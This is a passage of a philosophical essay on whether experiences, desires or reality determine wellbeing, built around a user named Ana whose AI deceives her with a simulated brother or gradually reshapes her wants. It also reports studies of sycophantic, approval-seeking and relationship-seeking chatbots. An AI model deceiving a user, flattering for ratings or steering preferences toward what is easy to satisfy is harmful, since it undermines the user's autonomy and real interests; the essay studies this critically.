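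One way around the problem is to put money at stake. *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) describes a planned experiment in which participants choose for a man called Alex. He will receive two economics books with handwritten notes that are either genuinely from the books' authors or fake. Alex wants the genuine notes, but neither he nor anyone else will be able to tell the difference afterwards. Participants say how much they would take from his surprise cash bonus to make sure he gets them.

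*What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports experiments by two economists in which participants made choices for other people. For 42 percent of participants, a person's wellbeing didn't depend on what that person believed. For 22 percent it depended only on the person's beliefs, and for 29 percent it depended on both beliefs and reality. So about seven in ten gave some weight to reality. A note in a book matters less than a brother, but this is the closest test so far of the deceived version of Ana's life, and most participants' answers conflict with hedonism.

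### Could the intuition be useful but wrong?

Hedonists can accept that nearly everyone prefers the real life and still deny that it is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this their strongest reply. The reply starts from the paradox of hedonism, that people usually get more pleasure if they don't aim at it. Someone who keeps checking how much they are enjoying a game can't become absorbed in it, and so enjoys it less. Believing that a game or a friendship is worth something apart from the pleasure it brings also helps people enjoy it.

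If so, people who value things besides pleasure will tend to have more pleasant lives. Hedonists therefore have a reason to encourage those values in themselves and their children, even though they think the values are mistaken. Our feeling that a real brother is better than a simulated one could be useful in the same way, because people who care whether their friends are genuine are less likely to be cheated and hurt. On this view, the feeling guides us well in ordinary life but misleads us about Ana, who is deceived but will never be hurt, much as a fear of heights can persist on a safe glass floor.

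The reply explains how we could have the intuition even if hedonism were true. To undermine the intuition, hedonists also need a reason to think we actually acquired it this way. The paradox doesn't provide one, because it shows only that caring about things other than pleasure can be pleasant, which is equally true if those things are good for us in themselves. Someone who thinks friendship is valuable in itself would also expect people to enjoy it more when they aren't using their friends to get pleasure.

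The philosopher Matthew Silverstein tries to explain where the intuition against the experience machine comes from. He argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay off the machine. But his explanation depends on a controversial theory of motivation, and the people who turn down a lifetime of bliss seem to be evidence against that theory.

The reply may also undermine hedonism itself. The belief that pleasure is good for us is useful too, since it leads us to eat, rest and look for company. If a belief's usefulness were enough to discredit it, hedonists would have to give up the belief their own theory starts from. They can say that we know directly that pleasure is good, by feeling it, and don't need intuitions about strange cases. Opponents will answer that even if feeling pleasure shows us that it is good, it can't show us that nothing else is.

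The debunking reply lets hedonists keep their view but gives others little reason to adopt it. The reply seems most plausible when our reactions to a case change with irrelevant details, as they do with Nozick's machine. Judgements comparing two equally pleasant lives have so far been more stable, though researchers have tested them much less.

### Ana and the machine

The stronger argument depends on a pair of lives almost exactly like plain Ana's and deceived Ana's. Anyone who thinks plain Ana's life is even slightly better for her has to reject hedonism and every other theory on which only experiences count.

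However, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we prefer the real life in such comparisons because it does more good for other people. Ana has a real brother who hasn't heard from her in years, and it is easy to feel sorry for him and count that against her. Suppose instead that he is busy and happy and doesn't miss her. Deceived Ana still seems to lack something she cared about, though this judgement may be a little weaker than before.

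Plain Ana also talks to her brother by video, so the screen isn't what makes the difference. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a machine whose users share one virtual world, where they make choices and form friendships with each other. He doubts that such friendships are worth less than ordinary ones, and he now thinks the machine has distracted philosophers from asking which things besides pleasure are good for us. If he is right, deceived Ana's problem is that nobody is at the other end of the call, a problem that two siblings who met every week in a virtual world would not have.

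We can learn much less from the machine about the plain version. In that version, Ana lives in the real world and knows who wrote her novel and who is on the phone, so Nozick's worry about a man-made reality doesn't apply. His worry about what sort of person she is mostly doesn't apply either, because she herself can be patient or short with her brother. Still, an AI that takes care of everything difficult might leave her few chances to be brave or persistent.

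His first reason does apply, at least to the novel, because Ana wanted to write one and has a book that she didn't write. Nozick anticipated something like this. According to the reading notes *Experience machine*, he also imagined a transformation machine, which would make us the sort of people we want to be, and a result machine, which would produce the results we want in the world. He found these machines disturbing because they live our lives for us.

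Ana's AI is a result machine when it writes her novel, but not when she talks to her brother, because she has to do the talking even though the AI arranged the first conversation. Whether she is worse off for not having written the book depends on whether achievement is good for people in itself. Nozick's experience machine can't settle that question, because in the plain version of her case Ana has no illusion of having achieved anything.

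## Desire theories: which wants are met when every request is met

On a desire theory, plain Ana is worse off in one respect, because she wanted to write a novel herself and hasn't. We can say this without deciding whether writing novels is worth doing.

Much of the theory's appeal comes from this link between a person's good and what she cares about. The philosopher Peter Railton holds that whatever is good for someone must be something she would find at least a little compelling if she were rational and aware. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, likewise finds it hard to believe that we can benefit people by giving them things they don't care about and never will.

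### Adding up wants

The simplest desire theory adds the strength of every want that comes true and subtracts the strength of every want that doesn't:

wellbeing = sum of strengths of satisfied wants − sum of strengths of frustrated wants

As Parfit points out, the choice of unit doesn't affect the result, but we have to be able to compare the strengths of different wants.

Most desire theorists count only things a person wants for their own sake. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If it snows but she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. He has some doubts about the restriction, since a father who longs to see top grades on his son's report card seems to benefit from seeing them, even if he wants them only as a means to something else.

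A want is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied or even knows. If Ana's lost dog is safe with a family two towns away, her want for it to be safe is satisfied, even if she cries about the dog every night. Deceived Ana feels close to her brother every Sunday, but her want to be close to him isn't satisfied, because they aren't close.

Suppose Ana has six wants that matter to her for their own sake, with these invented strengths:

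| What Ana wants | Strength | Plain version | Deceived version |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be close to her brother | 40 | +40 | −40 |
| To write a novel herself | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| To have pleasant days | 25 | +25 | +25 |
| Not to be deceived about people she loves | 20 | +20 | −20 |
| To have real people read the novel | 15 | +15 | −15 |
| To read a good novel set in her home town | 10 | +10 | +10 |
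| Total | | 80 | −70 |

The two lives feel exactly the same, but their scores differ by 150. Three of Ana's wants, with strengths that add up to 75, come true in the plain version and fail in the deceived one. Each counts twice in the gap because it raises one total and lowers the other. Because the simulation isn't her brother, the deceived version would score lower even without her wish not to be deceived, at −50 compared with 60 in the plain version.

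Whether Ana loses anything depends on what she wants. Many of De Brigard's participants were willing to stay in a simulation. If someone wanted only the feeling of a brother's company, the simulated brother would provide it, and a desire theorist would see no loss.

### Wants about other people

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. If fulfilling any want makes a person's life go better, then the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

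He therefore considers a narrower view that he calls the Success Theory, on which only wants about one's own life count. To show which wants these are, he imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for him on this view, because his want for his children to live well is about their lives. But if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, that is bad for him even if he never finds out, because he wanted to be a successful parent, and that want is about his own life.

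Ana's desire to be close to her brother is about her own life in the same way. Her desire for him to be happy isn't, so deceived Ana gains nothing if he gets a job he loves. Her desire for real people to read the novel is borderline, because she isn't its author. Leaving it out would change the scores to 65 and −55.

The Success Theory may exclude too much. Some sports fans want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves, and it seems odd to deny that a win is good for them. Heathwood discusses an alternative that counts wants about anything, but only when their success or failure affects what the person is aware of or experiences. On this view, a fan who watches the team win benefits, but Parfit doesn't benefit from a recovery he never hears about.

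On this alternative, deceived Ana neither gains nor loses from frustrated wants that she believes have come true. She gets 25 for her pleasant days and 10 for reading the novel, and loses 30 for not having written it. Her total is 5, while plain Ana still has 80. The awareness requirement halves the gap between them. Some people will think deceived Ana's total is still too high. If your spouse has an affair and you never find out, many would say that the affair was bad for you, and the requirement rules that out.

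We could close the gap completely by counting every want that Ana believes has come true, so that both lives score 80. But the theory would then be hedonism with Heathwood's account of pleasure, rather than a theory about getting what one wants.

### Single wants or a whole life

The table lists only large, lasting wants. Ana also makes small requests all day, for a snack, a song or a warmer room. Suppose she makes 20 a day, each for a want of strength 0.1, and the AI grants them all. That adds 2 a day to her score, so after 35 days the granted requests have made up for deceived Ana's −70.

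This assumes that we count each lasting want once. If we count it again on every day that she has it, deceived Ana loses 70 and gains 2 each day, so she never makes up the loss. Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether it matters how long someone has a want. In a life full of small granted requests, the answer can decide whether those requests make up for lasting wants that go unmet. Plain Ana makes the same small requests, though, so she stays ahead of deceived Ana either way.

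A **summative** theory adds up all of a person's wants. A **global** theory uses only her wants about her life, or a large part of it, considered as a whole. On a global theory, Ana's wants for snacks and songs don't count, and what matters is which life she would prefer to lead. Deceived Ana has never compared her life with the plain version because she doesn't know there is a difference. But Parfit also counts the preferences people would have in the alternatives open to them, and since Ana wants her real brother, she would presumably choose the plain version.

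Parfit prefers global theories, partly because a summative theorist has to say that giving someone an addiction and a guaranteed supply of the drug can make their life better. But global theories have trouble with self-sacrifice. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines that you divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto yourself. You preferred this outcome after thinking about it, so a global theory seems to imply that it was the best one for you. A summative theorist can say that it was terrible for you, because you lost all the wants you would have gone on to satisfy.

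Another difficulty is that some people live from day to day and have no wants about their lives as a whole. It would be strange if nothing could be good for them. And when someone's plan for her life conflicts with what she wants today, we need a reason to think the plan should always take priority.

### Wants that change before they come true

Heathwood also describes wanting for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday, then coming to dread it as the day gets closer. It seems better for him not to jump, however long he had wanted to. The philosopher R. M. Hare's version of the theory gives this result because it counts only wants about what is happening while the person has them.

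This makes little difference to Ana's small requests if the AI grants them in seconds, but it matters more for wants about the distant future. If she wants people to go on reading the novel after her death, Hare's rule doesn't count it as a benefit to her when they do. Parfit argues that a success theorist should count events after death. If it can be bad for the exile that his children's lives went wrong without his knowing, it can also be bad for him if they go wrong after he dies, since death only guarantees that he will never know.

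A possible compromise is to ignore an old want only if the person wanted it satisfied on the condition that she still had it. The wish to skydive was probably conditional in this way, but wishes about one's own funeral usually aren't. Regret raises another problem for Hare. If Heathwood would spend years wishing he had jumped, perhaps he should have forced himself. This suggests that wants about the past should count, even if wants about the future don't. Heathwood explains the asymmetry by saying that we can often be aware that a want about the present or the past has been satisfied, but we can't yet experience the satisfaction of a want about the future.

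Plain Ana and deceived Ana keep their wants throughout, so this hardly affects their scores. It matters much more for someone who has lost a want. Under Hare's rule, a want she no longer has can't count against her present life.

### Wanting something without being attracted to it

Heathwood (2019) argues that "want" has two meanings. In the behavioural sense, we want whatever we are disposed to try to get, so anyone who freely does something must have wanted to do it. In the other sense, we want only what we find appealing and look forward to with some enthusiasm.

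Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who is about to go for a walk in the country when a depressed acquaintance asks him to come round. Gosling goes with a sinking heart. He must have wanted to visit, since nobody forced him, but he could also truthfully say that he didn't want to at all. Heathwood thinks only wants that involve genuine attraction matter for wellbeing.

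In Heathwood's main illustration, you are longing for the last slice of pizza, but you tell your friend you are full and let them have it, and you never regret the choice. In the behavioural sense, you got what you most wanted. If that kind of want counted, you would have acted in your own best interest, and your generosity would have involved no sacrifice. On Heathwood's view it did involve a sacrifice, because the pizza was what attracted you. He adds that if you were delighted to see your friend enjoy the slice, giving it away might really have been better for you.

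In another of his cases, which comes from Feldman, a woman called Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum. She overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she thinks that she wouldn't want that either. She would pay more to avoid it than for almost anything else she wants that day, and she does avoid it. But she is no better off than if she had never thought about it. If wants like this counted, an AI could improve Ana's life every morning by listing disasters that weren't going to happen, because she would want to avoid each one.

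Heathwood's restriction also makes the sum easier to defend. Choices show which of several things a person prefers, so they may give us only a ranking, which we can't add up. Attraction might come in amounts, as the formula requires, but it is harder to measure. Economists tend to use the behavioural sense partly because they can observe choices.

An AI is in a similar position, because a request is also behaviour. Ana might keep asking for something after it has lost its appeal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some of the chatbots tried to build a relationship with the user, and others were cool and formal. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11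 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the 20th session the difference had fallen to 4 points, yet people had become sadder about parting from them.

Across the whole trial, 23 percent of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. But Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by how sad people felt when the conversations ended, which isn't the same as a bare disposition to seek something out. The result shows that wanting and enjoyment can separate within a month, but it doesn't show that these people no longer found their chatbots attractive in Heathwood's sense.

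### What Ana asks for and what she wants

The deceived version scores badly partly because the AI didn't really grant some of Ana's requests. In the plain version it granted all of them, and she still loses 30 points for the novel. So even an AI that grants every request honestly can leave important wants unmet.

An AI can meet every request and still leave some wants unmet, because people don't ask for everything they want. Ana wants the AI not to deceive her, but she never asked for this because it didn't occur to her that she would need to. We don't notice much of what we want until it is missing.

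Other wants can't be fulfilled by asking the AI. Ana wants to write a novel herself, and nothing the AI writes can fulfil that want. She might also want her brother to ring her without any prompting. If she asks the AI to arrange a call, her brother will have been prompted, so her want will still be unfulfilled.

The desire to be needed is even harder for an AI to satisfy. Ana's brother used to ring her when his car broke down, but now his own AI sends a taxi. He gets home sooner, and nobody has treated her badly. To make him need her again, her AI would have to stop him from getting help elsewhere, which would be bad for him. It could deceive her into thinking he needed her, but her desire would still be frustrated.

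A different request would sometimes remove these conflicts, but a more capable AI wouldn't. Suppose Ana had asked the AI to teach her to write, which it could also have done, and had finished a good novel that people enjoyed reading. All six wants in the table would have been met, and she would have scored 140 instead of the 80 she got in the plain version by asking for the book.

People make similar mistakes with the assistants they have now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. In some, people had asked Claude to draft messages to partners, former partners or relatives, sent them, and immediately regretted it. A typical reaction was "It wasn't me", because they had wanted to say something themselves and had sent somebody else's words.

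Signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not come back and tell the chatbot. These users asked for the scripts and usually accepted them without much resistance, and Anthropic stresses that Claude wasn't pushing them in a particular direction.

### Approval now and endorsement later

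Developers often use people's ratings to train AI assistants, so it matters whether people still endorse a reply once they know what came of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with 200 people in a simulated online shop. The researchers assigned each shopper a requirement, such as a particular television resolution, and the shopper asked a chatbot which products met it. Shoppers rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterwards, with a regret rate of 64 percent. Another, trained on ratings that took the outcome into account, scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23 percent. The first ratings were too close to show which chatbot had served people better. However, because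 the requirements were assigned, shoppers may have cared about them less than about their own wants.

Ratings can also favour agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss political questions with one of four versions of the same chatbot. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the default version. In a separate test where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82 percent of the time and the default version 60 percent. The accuracy-first version's tone may explain some of its lower rating, and nobody asked the participants again later. Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average.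 Approval was below average when there were signs that people had then acted against their own values, partly because those signs included expressions of regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Deceived Ana would probably do the same, since she doesn't know anything is wrong.

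## Wants that have been created or changed so that they are easy to meet

Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. They can explain what is wrong with deceived Ana's life, because she still wants her real brother. Reshaped Ana hardly thinks of him and has everything she now wants, so it isn't obvious what a desire theorist could object to in her life.

### A craving and its supply

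Parfit imagines telling someone who accepts a summative theory that he is about to improve their life by injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he will give them ample supplies. The desire will be painful only if it goes unmet for an hour. The injections will be neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of each day will go on as before.

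Most people would rather not be injected with the addictive drug, and would always regret it. But their reasons might be fairly weak, such as disliking the thought of being addicted and having to carry the drug around. Suppose that every day a craving of strength 9 is satisfied and a wish of strength 3 to be free of the drug is frustrated. If we count both each day, the addict has a net gain of 6 units a day, or 2,190 a year. A summative theorist has to say that the injection was a benefit, which Parfit finds implausible.

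A rule that ignored any want a person would prefer not to have would also exclude the desire to be out of pain, as Parfit points out. Someone in agony would much rather not have that desire, because if they didn't mind their state, it wouldn't be painful. If the desire doesn't count, agony can't be bad for them, which is absurd.

Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to seek something and being attracted to it is more promising. If the addict reaches for the drug every morning without finding it at all appealing, the craving isn't the kind of want that matters for wellbeing. This may handle the addict's case, but it doesn't exclude reshaped Ana's want, because she looks forward to her series. She has no regrets either, so her life is harder for a desire theorist to criticise than the addict's.

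### Choosing wants because they are easy

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that if a good life consists of satisfied desires, we could do well by forming whatever desires are easiest to satisfy. In one version of his example, a man dreams of Olympic success and could pursue it with mixed results. He could instead take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily achieve. A summative theorist seems committed to recommending the pill.

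*The Desire Machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which minor brain surgery makes you want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates you any more and you feel good about the world, but you also lose any motive to change it and become lethargic. A desire theorist can object that Nozick's experience machine doesn't really give people what they want. That objection doesn't apply to the surgery, which changes people's wants to match the world.

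Forrester traces the problem to two ways of judging a change of desire. If we judge it by the person's earlier desires, almost every change looks like a mistake, because people who stop wanting something usually stop trying to get it. By that standard, we should never have given up our childhood desires. If we judge it by the person's later desires, those that are easier to satisfy have an advantage. A desire to take up woodworking would then be better than a desire to go to Mars, and a desire for something that has already happened would be better still.

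Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theories too. Philosophers have often assumed that it is a problem only for hedonists, though Bramble questioned this in 2016. Lowe and Stenberg's first objection closely resembles the familiar one to hedonism. Their second concerns whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to acquire a desire to plug in. You may now want real friends, which the machine can't provide. But if you came to want only a life on the machine, plugging in would really give you what you wanted.

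An AI could use the same method to raise deceived Ana's score, which was −70 because four of her six wants were frustrated. If the AI removed those four and left the simulation running, only her pleasant days and her enjoyment of the novel would count, and her score would rise to 35. If it then gave her a want of strength 50 for calls that feel like calls with a brother, her score would reach 85, above plain Ana's 80, even though her real brother still wouldn't have heard from her.

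### Three scores for reshaped Ana

A simpler set of wants makes it easier to see what a desire theorist could say about the steering. Suppose the AI has got Ana and her brother talking but has not yet begun to steer her. She has two wants of strength 10, to be close to her brother, which she is, and to write a novel, which she hasn't done. After several years of steering, she has neither want, and she and her brother have drifted apart again. She now has 20 wants of strength 2, for things such as episodes, baths and puzzles, and the AI meets them all.

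| Scoring rule | Before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the wants she has at the time | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Count only frustrated wants | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Hold her to her original wants | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The first rule assumes that a satisfied want is good for Ana wherever it came from. Her starting score was low, but steering her wants could have raised it even if she had started with everything she wanted. With the novel written and her brother close, she would have scored 20, and 11 small satisfied wants would have scored higher. The rule also sets no upper limit, so the AI could keep improving her life by giving her more wants and satisfying them.

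If only frustrated wants count, meeting a want leaves a person no better off than if they had never had it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a view of this kind. It is sensible about the addict, whose satisfied cravings add nothing and whose regret counts against the injection. But on this view Ana gains 10 units by no longer wanting to write, and she would have gained as much if the AI had left her wanting nothing at all. The view is also very pessimistic, because it implies that a life in which every want is met is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a life with even one unmet want is worse.

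Only the third rule treats the distance between Ana and her brother as a loss. It judges the rest of her life by the wants she had on some earlier date. If she discovers the cello at 40 and loves it, the rule doesn't count that as a benefit to her. We also need a reason to choose that date, since she presumably wanted other things at 12. Heathwood considers someone who will want poetry for the rest of his life, and argues that we don't make him better off by permanently giving him pushpin, a children's game, instead. He doubts that counting only informed desires would solve this problem, because a fully informed person can change her mind too.

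None of the three rules distinguishes reshaped Ana from informed Ana. If informed Ana started with the same two wants and has also lost touch with her brother, she too scores 40, 0 and −20. The third rule lowers her score because she changed her own mind, which seems wrong even to many people who object to the steering.

### Wants about a whole life

Parfit handles the addiction case by counting only global wants. The addict would rather not be addicted, and this is true whether or not they have had the injection. The cravings don't count separately, because the addict has already taken them into account when forming that preference.

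This works well for the addict, whose preference is the same in both lives, but Ana's preference changes. Without the steering she would choose the life with her brother in it, and with the steering she would choose the one with the series. Parfit would settle this as he settles the choice between the party and *King Lear*, by comparing how glad she would be of each life if she lived it. If her gladness would have a strength of 10 without the steering and 30 with it, then on this view the steered life is better for her.

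An AI that can change what Ana wants in the evening can probably also change what she wants from her life. A global theory gives a reason against the steering only if the AI leaves enough of her larger wants unchanged, or fails to make her very glad of the result. A designer who accepted the theory would therefore have a reason to make the AI change her larger wants first.

### Making wants and meeting them

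The philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarians who aim at satisfying desires must be ready to give up their loyalties and attachments whenever different ones promise more satisfaction. Brian Barry replied in 1989 that this misunderstands the value of satisfying desires. He argued that, on the more plausible view, it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have, but giving them new wants and satisfying those does no further good. He compared this to the view that we should make people happy but have no reason to create more happy people.

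Fehige gives an example that supports Barry. Suppose we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red, and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour. On Barry's view, an AI that makes Ana want puzzles and then supplies them hasn't done her a favour either.

Giving someone a new want sometimes seems to do them a favour. You might be grateful to the friend who got you interested in birdwatching, even if it satisfied no want you already had. Someone who cares about almost nothing also seems to be missing something, although little can frustrate them. And if it is bad for people to acquire wants that will be frustrated, we need to explain why it isn't good for them to acquire wants that will be satisfied.

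Barry's idea is also hard to turn into a scoring rule. Once Ana wants a puzzle, getting one is good for her, however she came to want it. If a neighbour hears that the AI is about to give her a taste for puzzles and buys her a book of them in advance, he has done her some good too. But then her new wants count towards how well her life goes, so a life with more of them met scores higher.

One rule avoids this by counting only the wants that a person has in every outcome we are comparing. It is the counterpart of necessitarianism, the view in population ethics that we should count only the people who will exist whatever we do. The rule works well in the addict's case. The cravings exist only if the injection takes place, so we ignore them, while the wish to be free of the drug exists either way and counts against the injection.

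Under this rule, both of Ana's possible lives score 0 because none of her wants count. After several years, she has the wants for her brother and the novel only if the AI doesn't steer her, and she has the 20 small wants only if it does. She has her original wants today whatever the AI does next, but counting today's wants for the years ahead would mean judging her later life by her original wants again. The problem gets worse if the AI has enough options to remove any want she has, because then no want is present in every outcome, and nothing the AI does could be good or bad for her.

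We could instead let the answer depend on who is judging Ana's life. The AI controls whether her new wants come into existence, so it can't count meeting them as a benefit to her, but her neighbour can because he has no such control. This captures part of Barry's idea, but it is odd for Ana to be doing well from her neighbour's point of view and badly from the AI's when both know the same facts about her. The AI could also look back on what it did as a benefit once it has finished steering her wants, because it no longer controls whether they exist.

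The philosopher Dale Dorsey applies the distinction to reasons for action rather than to wellbeing. He accepts that the shuffleboard pill would give the man a higher wellbeing score, but denies that the man has a self-interested reason to take it, because the man's reasons come from what he wants independently of the pill. This fits the common reaction that he shouldn't take it. But people who think it would be a tragedy for him to settle for shuffleboard usually seem to mean that he would be worse off.

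A desire theorist can more easily say that the steering was wrong because it failed to respect Ana's autonomy. This is a serious objection to what the AI did, and it can hold even if she is better off. But the theorist must weigh it against the good the steering did her, which may matter more if her new wellbeing score is high enough.

### Does it matter where a want came from?

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that the fact that advertising created a want does not in itself stop a person from benefiting when it is met. He imagines that late-night advertising makes him want nothing more than a Flowbee, a device for cutting hair with a vacuum cleaner. He may well have lost interest by the time it arrives. In that case it does him no good, because on the theory he defends, a person has to want something while getting it. If he broke his budget to pay for it, getting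 it may have been good in itself but bad for him overall, because it left other wants unmet. But if he is glad when it arrives and stays satisfied with it, Heathwood thinks he is better off, and that it would be paternalistic to deny this.

Critics might say that he doesn't *really* want the Flowbee, or that the want is inauthentic. Heathwood can make sense of this only as the claim that the want conflicts with many of his other wants. Halfway through the steering, Ana might have had ten of the small wants while still longing for her brother and the novel. These wants would have conflicted, since an evening spent on puzzles left no time for writing, and her score would have been 20 − 20 = 0. By the end, the AI had removed the conflict by removing the older wants. So if only conflict can make a want inauthentic, the objection no longer applies once the AI has steered her thoroughly enough.

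Heathwood thinks undemanding tastes can make a person worse off. Someone who likes only piped music and mashed potatoes may get bored of them, and may never want them as intensely as his twin wants Mozart and fine cooking. But if he will never be able to afford concerts and fancy dinners, he is probably better off keeping his tastes. Boredom and weak wants give Ana little reason to want her old life back, because the AI supplies new episodes and puzzles, and her small wants together outweigh the two strong ones.

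Beyond a lack of conflict, we could require new wants to be a coherent extension of the old ones. Forrester rejects this requirement. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones he had at five, yet nothing has gone wrong. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent but would be better off with some. Even if coherence gives you a reason not to enter the desire machine, your score would still be higher inside it. Ana's AI might also pass this test, because it changed her wants gradually over several years.

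Forrester proposes giving a satisfied desire more weight the more fitting it is, meaning the more its object is worth desiring for that person. Dog food, for example, is worth desiring for Forrester's dog but not for Forrester. Suppose Ana's wants for the novel and her brother have a weight of 1, and her wants for episodes and puzzles have a weight of 0.2. If we add up only satisfied desires, as Forrester describes, the steering lowers her total from 10 to 8. If we also subtract frustrated desires, it raises her total from 0 to 8, so she is still better off.

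So this proposal rules out the steering as a way to make Ana better off only if it is combined with the right view about frustration, or if it gives the small wants very little weight. It also requires a standard of what is worth wanting that doesn't come from Ana's own desires, and Forrester accepts that this makes the theory no longer purely subjective. The standard applies to informed Ana's puzzles too, so it can't explain why the steering in particular was bad for her.

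### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists have debated similar cases for decades as examples of adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limits on their options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to preferences that change without the person noticing, but he thinks deliberate efforts to change one's own desires can be reasonable.

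The economist Amartya Sen worries about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they have learned to want very little. If we judge how well they are doing by whether they get what they want, we may conclude that they need no help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed in an abusive marriage for years, partly because she thought women had to put up with abuse. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

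Ana fits this pattern only in part, because she could still ring her brother tonight, whereas the fox can't reach the grapes. She has as many options as before, but the AI has made some of them more attractive than others. Elster's complaint still applies to her, since the AI changed her wants without her noticing. It doesn't apply to informed Ana, who thought about her alternatives and made a choice, so Elster's account distinguishes the two cases and the scoring rules don't. But he was mainly interested in whether such preferences are rational and should guide social choices, and satisfying a preference that was formed badly might still be good for the person who has it.

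Other philosophers are less suspicious of adaptation. Donald Bruckner argues that people often have good reason to pursue the preferences they have adapted, as long as they endorse them on reflection. A runner who will never be fast enough to compete may do well to want something else. Dorsey calls adaptation a red herring, and thinks that any fault in an adaptive preference is one that other preferences can have too. Elizabeth Barnes warns that when disabled people report that their lives go well, as they often do, it is too easy to dismiss what they say by calling their preferences adaptive.

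Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad from another. After an experience that changes her deeply, a person may gain more from what she now wants than from what she used to want, even if a different change would have been better for her earlier self. This seems to describe reshaped Ana well. Tonight, a puzzle may do more for her than an hour at a desk trying to write, but several years ago she would have done better with an AI that encouraged her to write. Terlazzo's view doesn't give us a single score for Ana's whole life, though, and we need one to know how much she has lost.

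### AI systems that shape the wants they meet

Writers on AI have begun to treat this as a design problem. Most work on making AI systems do what people want takes people's preferences as given. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that if we judge a system only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences, we can't tell whether it respects its users or has shaped what they want. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI could become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow".

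Commercial motives could make this worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a risk of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards something profitable or politically useful while appearing to serve them. These arguments are conceptual and don't measure how often this happens.

The four-week chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues provides some evidence that an AI system can create a want for the companionship it offers. By the end, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking chatbots were about 6 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the more distant ones. In a separate group, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved people's mood, but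 this effect faded over the month, and the chatbots had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

This is partly like Parfit's drug, in that the participants acquired a want and it isn't clear that satisfying it did them any lasting good. But the effect was small, and it was on what people said they intended to do. The researchers also didn't test whether the new want replaced others, as the want for puzzles did in Ana's case.

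In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), users of companion chatbots explained that they became more invested because their companion was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening others. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companions often expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Users came to feel responsible for their companions and under pressure to stay with them or go back. These chatbots seem to have created a want in users to look after them, and given them endless chances to meet it. We can't tell from these accounts what the users would have wanted otherwise, and some may already have had few people to turn to.

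Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how an AI may influence its users, and the AI that reshaped Ana's wants would stay within most of them. One limit requires that the user endorse how things went, judging by the preferences she ends up with, and Ana does. Another forbids the AI from making her factual beliefs less accurate, and it never lied to her. A third limits conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments, and Ana has few deeper commitments left for her wants to conflict with.

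The limit most likely to stop the AI is the one on how far it may move Ana's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline policy. If we measure that distance by adding up changes in strength, Ana has lost two wants of strength 10 and gained 20 of strength 2, so the distance is 60. Kanwal and Tran cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period, so an AI can't avoid the limit by working slowly. But an inspiring teacher might move someone just as far. They therefore suggest the baseline should depend on the setting, and that an AI used in education could be compared with a human tutor. They also accept that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

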